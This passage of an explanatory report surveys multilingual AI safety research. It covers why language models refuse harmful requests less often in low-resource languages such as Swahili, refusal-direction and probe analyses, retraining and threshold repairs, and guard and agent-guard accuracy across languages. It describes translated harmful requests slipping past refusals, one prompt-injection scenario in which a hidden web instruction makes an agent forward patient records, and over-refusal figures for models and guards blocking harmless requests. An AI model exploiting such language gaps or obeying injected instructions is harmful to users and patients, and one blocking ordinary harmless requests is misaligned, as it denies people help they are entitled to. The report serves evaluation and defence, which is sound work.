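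| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |

Llama did worse in English on both sets of requests, while Gemma's result depended on the set. The translated requests contain new harmful details, so the columns differ in more than language.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested an earlier Llama of the same size on direct translations of HarmBench. That model's English rate was almost the same, at 13.5%, but its rates in nine other languages ranged from 4% to almost 50%. In the same study, English was among the least safe languages for Claude Sonnet 4 on HarmBench, though not on AdvBench. A buyer therefore can't assume that English is a model's safest or least safe language.

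### Safer, or only more reluctant?

MultiJail is a set of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get the highest possible θ. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to eight safety tests and up to 192 models, and included harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that scored well on two of the main refusal tests tended to score badly on these harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

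Grok's lower unsafe rate in Bengali could therefore mean that it recognizes harm better in Bengali, or that it refuses more requests of every kind in that language. Zhang and colleagues' results can't distinguish these two explanations, but researchers could do so by sending each model matched harmless requests in every language.

θ is also easy to misread as a measure of true safety. *Position* (2025), a critique of AI testing methods, points out that two models with the same share of correct answers can get different ability scores if they fail on different questions. In the retest, 43% of configurations moved at least ten places when the researchers ranked them by θ instead of the raw rate. A health service choosing a model would do better to look at how each one handles medical requests in Swahili than to rely on either ranking.

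### Answers that change from run to run

Answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali were less consistent across the ten runs than answers in languages with more data. Inconsistency can matter even when the average rate of unsafe answers is the same. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in both English and Swahili. In English it always fails on the same tenth of the requests, but in Swahili every request has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer on each run. After ten runs, 10% of the English requests have produced at least one unsafe answer, compared with about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of the Swahili requests.

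The Tanzanian team should therefore send each Swahili request several times and record how often the answer changes. A single run could give the right average and still miss most of the requests that sometimes fail.

The team could not afford to collect 1.9 million answers, but far fewer may be enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions could estimate a model's score on several individual tests, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. They think the method could make testing in low-resource languages cheaper, but calibrating the questions in each language would first require giving the full test to many models.

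Results from other languages can help with that choice. When Zhang and colleagues hid all the answers in one language and predicted them from the other nine, the formula gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. English tests can help a team decide which requests to try first in Swahili, but they can't replace testing in Swahili.

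### What remains unexplained

Eleven of the 16 models were smaller, cheaper versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some of them already old, such as Claude 3 Haiku. The retest included none of the strongest models available in December 2026, and its MultiJail requests date from 2023. The pattern may therefore differ in current systems and for newer kinds of misuse.

Zhang and colleagues don't know why some models are weakest in English. Because the pattern differs by company, they suspect that developers balance helpfulness and safety differently. A company might get this result if it trained its model to refuse less and did most of that training in English. Testing that idea would require looking at what happens inside a model when it refuses.

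## Why refusals fail in some languages, and training meant to repair them

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. With an open model, researchers can compare the activations for harmful requests with those for harmless ones. These comparisons help explain why a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Swahili, and the repair needed depends on the explanation.

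### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusals in English depend largely on one pattern in the activations, the refusal direction. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for many harmless ones, and subtract:

v = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

Dividing by the length leaves a pure direction with a length of 1. The strength of a new request along it is a projection:

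s = h · v

Here h is the list of activations for the request at one layer. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The higher s is, the more the request resembles the harmful ones and the more likely the model is to refuse. The same direction works for many kinds of harm, which fits the retest's use of a single number, θ, to represent a configuration's general tendency to answer safely.

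Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request with s above 1.0. A harmful request in English has s = 2.0, so the model refuses it. Its translation has s = 0.6, so the model answers. Three accounts could explain the low score, and further measurements would tell them apart:

| Account | Further measurement (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| The model does not recognize the harm in this language | Harmless requests in the language also score about 0.6 |
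| The model recognizes the harm but does not act on it | Harmless requests score about −0.4, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate the two kinds |
| The harm registers mostly in another direction | The harm signal has a strength of 2.0 but lies at 73° to the refusal direction, and 2.0 × cos 73° ≈ 0.6 |

If the model doesn't recognize the harm, it probably needs more text and training in the language. In the other two cases it already has the information, and a repair only has to connect it to refusal.

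### Harm recognized but not refused

Earlier researchers had mostly blamed poor recognition. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested that explanation on three open models in 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language and used a judge model to identify refusals.

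| Harmful requests refused | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |

Aziz and colleagues then computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored the other requests along it. In most languages, including some where the models rarely refused, a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages. When the researchers artificially raised the scores, many of the missing refusals returned, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase. This matches the second row of the table of accounts.

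The sorting result shows that a researcher can use the activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model may not use the same information. The direction may also partly reflect subject or style, because the harmful requests came from collections of misuse and the harmless ones from ordinary instructions. The restored refusals show that the direction affects behavior. They are weaker evidence that the model recognizes harm, since a large enough increase along the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too.

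### Harm that barely registers

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used a harder comparison, pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless twin that had the same structure and similar length, with only the harmful phrases changed. They machine-translated the pairs to cover 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Spanish down to Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the top tier and more than 70% in the bottom two.

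For each language, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier meant to distinguish harmful activations from harmless ones. The probes worked well in the first three tiers but deteriorated in the lowest. For Yoruba and Zulu, their accuracy in the later layers was close to chance.

They also measured the angle between the pattern that represents harm in English and the corresponding pattern in each of the other languages. It was 40° to 65° in the top tier, depending on the model, and 85° to 90° in the lowest. At 90°, a harm signal has no projection onto the English pattern, however strong it is. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that harmful content in low-resource languages often fails to trigger the refusal mechanism even though the mechanism is intact. They classify most failures as mixed, meaning that both the harm signal and its effect on refusal were weak.

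The angles can't be the whole explanation, because models usually refuse in top-tier languages despite angles of up to 65°. The three models also differed internally. Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal in Llama and the multilingual model Aya, but a stronger one in Qwen.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Aziz and colleagues' "action failure" is close to Ifebi and colleagues' "subthreshold activation", in which the model represents the harm but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. Both groups find this in languages with moderate or small amounts of data.

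The two studies disagree about Yoruba. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless requests far better than chance in every language, while Ifebi and colleagues could barely do so in Yoruba. This may be because Aziz and colleagues measured each model at one layer near the middle, whereas Ifebi and colleagues' probe did worst in late layers. It may also be because the matched pairs in Ifebi and colleagues' test are harder to tell apart than a misuse request and an ordinary instruction. Most likely, recognition of harmful requests weakens gradually as data become scarcer, but still works in many languages where refusals are already unreliable.

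A probe trained on Swahili could detect harm, but a direction fitted mainly to English barely separated harmful from harmless Swahili requests in any of the three models. The direction that Aziz and colleagues computed from ten languages did separate them, so a direction pooled across languages may transfer better than one fitted mainly to English.

Both papers also count every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, so even a confused, useless reply raises the failure rate. Ifebi and colleagues excluded very short replies and replies in the wrong language, but that would not catch a fluent answer to a different question. They also used direct machine translations of their requests, while native or culturally familiar speakers adapted the requests in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) for several African languages.

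### Is the direction shared by languages with very little data?

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that one refusal direction works in all the languages in which a model has learned to refuse reliably. Only one of their 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. Ivanova (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

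| Language | Resource class | Separation of harmful and harmless requests | Harmful requests not refused | After strengthening the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5% | – |
| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

The separation score would be 1 for two tight, distant groups and about 0 for overlapping groups. The English direction influenced refusals in all three added languages. Strengthening it nearly eliminated refusal failures in Belarusian but only roughly halved them in Bashkir and Tajik. A direction computed from Belarusian requests also worked in other languages, while directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had little reliable effect, even in their own language.

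Ivanova therefore describes the universality as graded. This makes sense, because if a model barely separates harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir, the difference between the two averages will be mostly noise. A repair should take its direction from languages in which the model already refuses well. Aziz and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. They found that a few examples in a low-resource language were more useful for adjusting the shared direction than for computing a new one.

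The Bashkir signal was partly present, and it most resembled the English one in layers later than the one used for the main measurements. A test at a single layer can therefore understate what a model recognizes. The study covers only one model, and one of its languages, Belarusian, is in class 3 and so isn't low-resource by the definition used here. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, so the check is least reliable for Bashkir.

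### Why safety training helped so little in 2024

In 2024, *The Language Barrier* reported that safety training in the affected language hardly helped, although it should help if models often recognize harm without acting on it. The researchers started with Llama-2-7B before any safety training and used machine translations of an English set of preferred and rejected answers. They covered five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian.

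They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model learns people's preferences and then scores the language model's answers during training. The table gives harmful answers as a share of answers that were harmful or proper refusals.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
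|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own safety-trained version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning worked about half as well in the low-resource languages, and reinforcement learning did almost nothing there. Much of that second failure came from the reward model, which picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones. That is no better than chance, so the language model was learning from random scores.

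The researchers argued that the limit comes from pretraining, in which the model saw too little text in these languages for later training to build on. Their direct test provides weak evidence for this. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed the same. Poor translation is another possible cause, since a small open translation model produced all the non-English training examples.

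### Using what the model learned in English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to get around noisy translations by using the model's own English behavior as the target. MPO stands for Multilingual reward gap Optimization. The reward gap measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

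In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token (piece of text) in the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as one in the unsafe answer in English, but only about 1.05 times (e^0.05) as probable in Swahili.

The method has three steps:

1. Take 100 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine-translate them into six other languages.
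2. Measure the English reward gap for each request in the original model.
3. Train the model to bring the gap in each other language towards the English one, while keeping its internal representation of the English requests nearly unchanged.

On MultiJail, the average failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, and its rate in Bengali fell from 49.5% to 12.4%. Gemma-2-9B started with a lower average, which fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. General knowledge scores outside English dropped by less than a point, and mathematics scores rose. However, the main results from Zhao and colleagues include no test of harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from over-blocking.

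They also trained Llama on the same translated examples with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Failures fell from 20.3% to 3.2% in Chinese, but only from 37.8% to 37.1% in Swahili. The same pattern appeared in 2024 with an older model. The English target seems to have made the difference, because when Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap as the target instead, the model became less safe on average than before training.

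Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, did without prepared answers altogether. Their method uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student:

1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the same request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
3. Either the teacher or the student writes an answer, depending on the version of the method.
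4. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. It gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which are often the words of a refusal.
5. The teacher stays fixed, so errors in the student can't spread to it.

The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested ten languages. When the teacher wrote the answers, Llama-3-8B's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.9%. In Javanese, which was not in the training data, it fell from 39.4% to 11.1%. Knowledge scores dropped by 1.6 points and mathematics scores hardly changed. Qin and colleagues put the cost of producing answers for MPO and similar methods at $1,200, while their own method needs no such answers. They too focus on harmful requests and leave over-blocking out of their main comparison.

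MPO performed worse in their retest than in the original test. It lowered Llama-3-8B's average failure rate to 11.8%, but the failure rate in Bengali rose from 14.0% to 22.2%.

Both methods depend on the model having good safeguards in English. They would suit the GPT models in the retest, which were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese. But they could transfer weak safeguards to other languages in the Grok models, which were weakest in English.

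### Writing more safety examples

Deng and colleagues proposed having a model generate its own multilingual safety data, and *How I Aligned Your Model* applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. A model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, translates the rest, and fills the blanks in the new language with general harmful terms, local groups or events, or harmless words. The harmless versions are meant to teach a model when not to refuse. Other models check the results. The researchers produced training and test data in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests.

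They then fine-tuned open models on refusals and helpful answers, and applied DPO to pairs of answers that each fine-tuned model had written itself. The table covers safety and over-blocking in 60 languages.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
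| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

The gains were nearly as large in languages missing from the training data. Olmo became safer but also refused many more harmless requests. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the true rate of over-refusal may be lower. All four models lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics, and the researchers suspect this was partly due to the ordinary instruction data they mixed in.

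The researchers measured the unsafe rates on test requests based on a different English collection from the training data. But they built both sets by the same method, so the training may work less well on requests that people write themselves. On a separate test of toxic text, Llama and the older Apertus model became slightly worse, while the other two models improved.

Natural examples avoid the problem of templates, but someone has to collect them. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) gathered toxic and harmless posts from local forums in Singlish, a Singaporean creole based on English with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They put the posts into conversational requests and used GPT-4o to write refusals for the toxic ones. They fine-tuned SEA-Lion, a Llama-3 model adapted to South-East Asian languages, then used KTO, which trains a model on answers marked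 individually as good or bad and, unlike DPO, doesn't need a better and a worse answer to the same request.

Toxic answers to unsafe requests fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The abstract gives the reduction as 99%, which matches the final refusal rate of 99.6% rather than the change in toxicity. The final toxicity and refusal rates add up to more than 100%, so the toxicity detector must have flagged some refusals, perhaps because they repeated an insult. False refusals rose only from 0.2% to 1.0%, and general ability fell by about 3%.

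The harmless examples made this possible. When Lim and colleagues applied KTO without them, the model refused 30.6% of harmless requests. With DPO, which could use only the unsafe requests, it refused 24.0%. A developer collecting Swahili safety data should therefore put as much effort into harmless questions about medicines as into dangerous ones. But Singlish is so close to English that we can infer little from this success about languages a model hardly knows.

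Careless training can also weaken safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which some models trained to copy a stronger model's refusals became up to 16.6 points easier to attack, because the copied refusals included ambiguous ones. Another study found that teaching a model a new language with harmless text weakened its existing refusals. Anyone who adapts an open model to Swahili should therefore retest its safety, even if the new data are harmless.

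### Adjusting the threshold without retraining

If a model recognizes harm but the score falls short, changing how it uses the score may be enough. The repair that Aziz and colleagues tested leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Compute a harm direction in each of the ten high-resource languages and combine them into ten main directions.
2. Train a small classifier to detect harm from a request's position along these directions.
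3. Adjust it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
4. When a user's request arrives, raise its harm score if the classifier finds it harmful, and lower the score otherwise to avoid a needless refusal.

| Average over six low-resource languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
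| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |

Without the 64 local examples, Llama refused only 24.3% of harmful requests after the repair, fewer than before it. Qwen also had a serious problem in Yoruba that the averages don't show. It refused 39.8% of harmless requests before the repair and 48.6% after it.

Aziz and colleagues report that the models kept their general ability, but their test could hardly have shown a loss. The models scored between 23% and 35% on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

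In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier missed, so a better classifier would help. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier caught but the model still didn't refuse, which changing the threshold would not fix.

### How much of the pretraining limit remains

The Swahili results give the clearest comparison with 2024. Failures include confused or invalid answers as well as harmful ones, and the tests differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

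| Repair | Model | Failures in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, tested by Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% → 37.1% |
| MPO | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% → 10.8% |
| MPO, retested by Qin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 69.5% → 14.9% |
| Self-distillation | Llama-3-8B | 69.5% → 6.0% |
| Self-distillation | Qwen-3-8B | 94.9% → 63.8% |
| Adjusted classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% → 46.3% |
| Adjusted classifier | Gemma-2-9B | 13.8% → 3.3% |

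Later work has overturned the practical conclusion that safety training can do little for low-resource languages. Self-distillation cut Llama's failures in Swahili by more than 90%, even though Swahili wasn't among its training languages. The training method used in 2024 therefore contributed substantially to that year's weak results, and the use of an older model probably did too.

Pretraining still limits how much safety training can improve Qwen-3. Its failure rate after training was 63.8%, with 57.1 points from invalid answers and 6.7 from unsafe ones. The model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a usable reply in Swahili. Qin and colleagues found the same weakness in Swahili in other Qwen models, so Qwen's high failure rates in the studies of refusal directions may also consist largely of useless answers. Safety training can stop such a model from helping an attacker, but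 the model still can't help people with legitimate questions, such as the parent with the open medicine bottle.

All of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. If the Tanzanian team uses a commercial service, only the developer can make these repairs. The team could use the adjusted classifier only with an open model, because commercial services don't let customers read or change activations. The team would need 64 Swahili requests for the adjustment and a separate set, including ordinary medical questions, to check the result.

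## Guard models: what happens when the user does not write in English

A team that can't retrain its main model can still choose a guard model to put around it. A good guard could make up for the main model's weak refusals in Swahili, provided the two models don't miss the same requests.

### Stated coverage and measured accuracy

Developers usually advertise a guard by the number of languages it covers. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page lists results for English and seven other languages. PolyGuard, an open guard from 2025, covers 17, and according to *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) its training data contain 1.91 million examples. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119. Developers expect a guard to work in the languages they list, but its accuracy can vary a great deal among them.

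A guard's recall is the share of harmful texts that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. On Meta's own test of model answers, Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% in English and an average of 43% across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Its false positive rate also falls, from 11% to 3%, so it flags both harmful and harmless answers less often in those languages.

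Suppose the main model answers 10% of harmful requests in English and 20% in another language. If the guard's misses are unrelated to which requests the model answers, about 3.1% of harmful requests get through both layers in English (10% × the guard's 31% miss rate). In the other language, 11.4% get through (20% × 57%), which is nearly four times the English rate.

A guard can also perform unevenly across the languages it officially covers. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard on hate speech in eleven languages. They used hateful sentences without slurs or insults, and harmless sentences that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it.

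| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard-8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hateful missed, Qwen3Guard-8B | Hateful missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 63.5% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 61.2% | 24.3% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

Both guards can barely distinguish hateful from harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, yet they have their lowest false positive rates there, so a test of over-blocking alone would make it look like the best-served language. PolyGuard ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one 87% of the time in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in this form of Hindi, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the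 other. A larger model doesn't help much in Arabic or Hindi either. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the same measure from 65% to 81% on average in the other nine languages, but only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and not at all in Hindi.

Both guards check requests to a chatbot and were not designed to moderate hate speech, so the absolute error rates are a poor measure of how well they do their normal work. The differences between languages are more informative. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since two of them founded a company that detects harmful behavior online and the third advises it.

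None of those eleven languages is low-resource. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) includes a small check on Swahili, comparing two guards' verdicts on model answers with human verdicts. Qwen Guard's verdicts matched the human ones on all 50 Korean answers but only 70% of the Swahili answers. For Gemma Guard, from Google's Gemma family, the figures were 88% for Korean and 64% for Swahili. With only 50 answers, the true figure behind Qwen Guard's 70% could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The human raters read every answer in a Korean translation by GPT-5, so translation errors may explain some of the disagreement. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, also found that guards score highest in English.

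OpenAI's guards appear in a comparison by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*. It uses F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that really are harmful):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Average scores over six multilingual tests were 0.77 for PolyGuard, 0.71 for OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.69 for Qwen3Guard-8B, 0.57 for OpenAI's commercial moderation tool and 0.55 for Llama Guard 4. Guards therefore differ widely on multilingual text, and Qwen3Guard-8B, which covers 119 languages, did worse than PolyGuard, which covers 17. The comparison doesn't separate these scores by language, so it can't show a language gap.

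### How translated training data can make a script look dangerous

Llama Guard 4 flags too little outside English, but a guard can also flag too much. Astroware AI trained an early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, an open guard released in July 2026, on harmful requests it had translated into other languages, but left all the harmless examples in English. The guard then flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

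A simple formula shows why. If a guard treats the script and the content of a text as separate clues, then:

odds of harm = odds from the content × (share of harmful training examples in this script ÷ share of harmless training examples in this script)

Suppose 20% of the harmful examples are in Chinese characters, but only 0.1% of the harmless ones are. The last factor is then 200. If the content of a Chinese sentence suggests a 1% chance of harm, this factor changes the odds from 1:99 to 200:99, or a 67% chance. The guard has learned a pattern that holds in its training data but not among people who write Chinese.

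HaloGuard's remedy is to make the last factor close to 1:

1. For each of its narrow categories of harm, the company generates a harmful request and a harmless twin with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. A request for help with arson might have a twin about how investigators recognize arson.
2. Language models translate both into 46 languages, keeping the tone, so that a blunt message doesn't become a polite one.
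3. Filters remove refusals by the translating model and text that repeats itself.
4. For harmful requests, another model checks that the translation still asks for the same thing.

The last step failed in some African languages. In an Amharic trial, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the company turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Quality control is therefore weakest in the languages where translation is least reliable. For example, one provider's Yoruba output had repetition in more than 27% of cases.

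The company tested the finished guard on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of requests in 17 languages:

| Language | Harmless blocked, small version | Harmless blocked, large version | Harmful missed, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
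| Hindi | 68.5% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* labels the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but the published averages add up only if each row covers a single language, and Hindi and Thai are the only candidates in the test. The paper calls the repair partial because over-blocking exceeds the English level in every group, but it takes its English rate of 4.3% from separate, English-only tests. On the test used for the other languages, the English rate is 22.1%, close to the rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. Matched translation therefore seems to have worked for those four languages and failed badly for Hindi and Thai.

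The company blames the failure on a small share of harmful examples, 28.7% of the data for Indian languages and 30.1% for South-East Asian ones. But the share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean was even smaller, at 25.4%, and a shortage of harmful examples would more likely make a guard flag too little. The cause remains unclear. Swahili and six other African languages make up 8.4% of the training data, but PolyGuardPrompts includes none of them, so a buyer in Tanzania cannot tell from these results how well the guard works there.

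### Guards that check an agent's actions

An agent guard reads the user's request, the record of an AI agent's actions so far, and the agent's next proposed action, then allows or blocks that action. If the health service's assistant could send email, an agent guard might stop an instruction hidden in a web page from making the assistant forward patient records.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested whether the language of the user's request changes these verdicts. They started with 1,220 recorded steps from an existing English test, 868 labelled safe and 352 unsafe, in settings such as banking and travel. The steps come from just 58 different user instructions. They translated only the instructions, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the agent's notes, its actions and the labels unchanged, so the correct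 verdict is the same in every language.

A verdict might still change because the guard is erratic, or because any rewording would upset it. The study has a control for each. The placebo changes only the spacing of the English instruction, for instance by adding a space at the end. The paraphrases reword the instruction in English in six ways, including typing errors, a terse style and a version written by a person. The main measure subtracts the placebo's effect:

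changed verdicts beyond placebo = share changed by translation − share changed by placebo

TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish and 4.5% under the placebo, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo alone. Without that control, this noise could have been mistaken for sensitivity to wording.

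The 19 guards ranged from leading commercial models to small open ones. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the effect grew as languages became less well-resourced:

| Changed verdicts beyond placebo, in points | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four guards built for agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Five small general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
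| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The specialized guards were the least stable, perhaps because they were trained on English examples. English paraphrases had a smaller effect than translation. No general model changed by more than 1.4 points beyond its placebo. ShieldAgent, the specialized guard that changed most, moved 3.5 points beyond placebo under paraphrase and 7.7 under translation.

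A changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of safe steps in English and fewer in every other language. The error rates show who is harmed and how:

| Guard | Safe steps blocked in English | Change in Swahili | Change in Amharic | Unsafe steps caught in English | Change in Swahili | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0 | 0 | 97.7% | 0 | 0 |
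| Nemotron 3.5 (30 billion parameters) | 33.8% | −0.8 | +5.0 | 97.7% | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion) | 30.3% | +0.8 | +2.8 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron Nano (9 billion) | 17.2% | −1.0 | −1.4 | 54.0% | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| TS-Guard (7.6 billion) | 7.1% | −2.2 | +1.8 | 89.2% | −0.6 | +0.3 |

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to over-block, while every statistically significant loss of recall came from a guard with fewer than 10 billion. But size is only a rough guide. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, blocked slightly fewer safe steps in most languages, and TS-Guard over-blocked in German, Turkish and Amharic despite being small.

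These shifts are small compared with the differences between guards in English. Nemotron Nano missed 162 of 352 attacks in English and 188 in Amharic, a difference of 26, while Gemini missed only about 8 in English. Replacing Nemotron Nano with a better guard would therefore help a team far more than closing its language gap.

The errors are also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps when a request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish. For one list of diary tasks, a small Nemotron guard blocked none of the steps in English and 62% in Swahili. Long requests with several numbered tasks caused many of the errors. For a user, the assistant would usually work but occasionally refuse to do anything. This unevenness also makes the results less certain, because 58 instructions are a small sample, and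 Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

### Why the verdicts change, and how far to trust the result

In about 60% of the steps, the agent's own notes repeat the request in English. Guards that lost recall changed more verdicts on those steps, which suggests they react to a mismatch between a Swahili request and English notes. Most of the over-blocking guards changed more verdicts on steps where the notes did not repeat the request. They may treat an unfamiliar language itself as a sign of risk, as the early HaloGuard did with Chinese characters.

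The mismatch is partly a product of the experiment, because the notes come from agents that had received English requests. An agent serving a Swahili speaker might write its notes in Swahili, which would match the request. Many agents reason in English whatever language the user writes in, so the mismatch can happen in practice, but the study doesn't show how often. Keeping everything else identical makes the comparison clean, but it also makes the test less like real use.

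The reassuring result for frontier guards also needs caution. Their error rates moved by about a point at most, but Gemini was the only one that the researchers ran in Swahili and Amharic. Gemini also gave the same verdicts in all 3,660 comparisons when they removed the user's request, so translating the request could not have misled it. In this test the agent's history contained enough information to spot an attack, but sometimes only the request shows whether an action is legitimate. For example, sending a patient's file to another clinic is fine if the patient's doctor asked for it. A test with more such cases might reveal a language gap in Gemini too.

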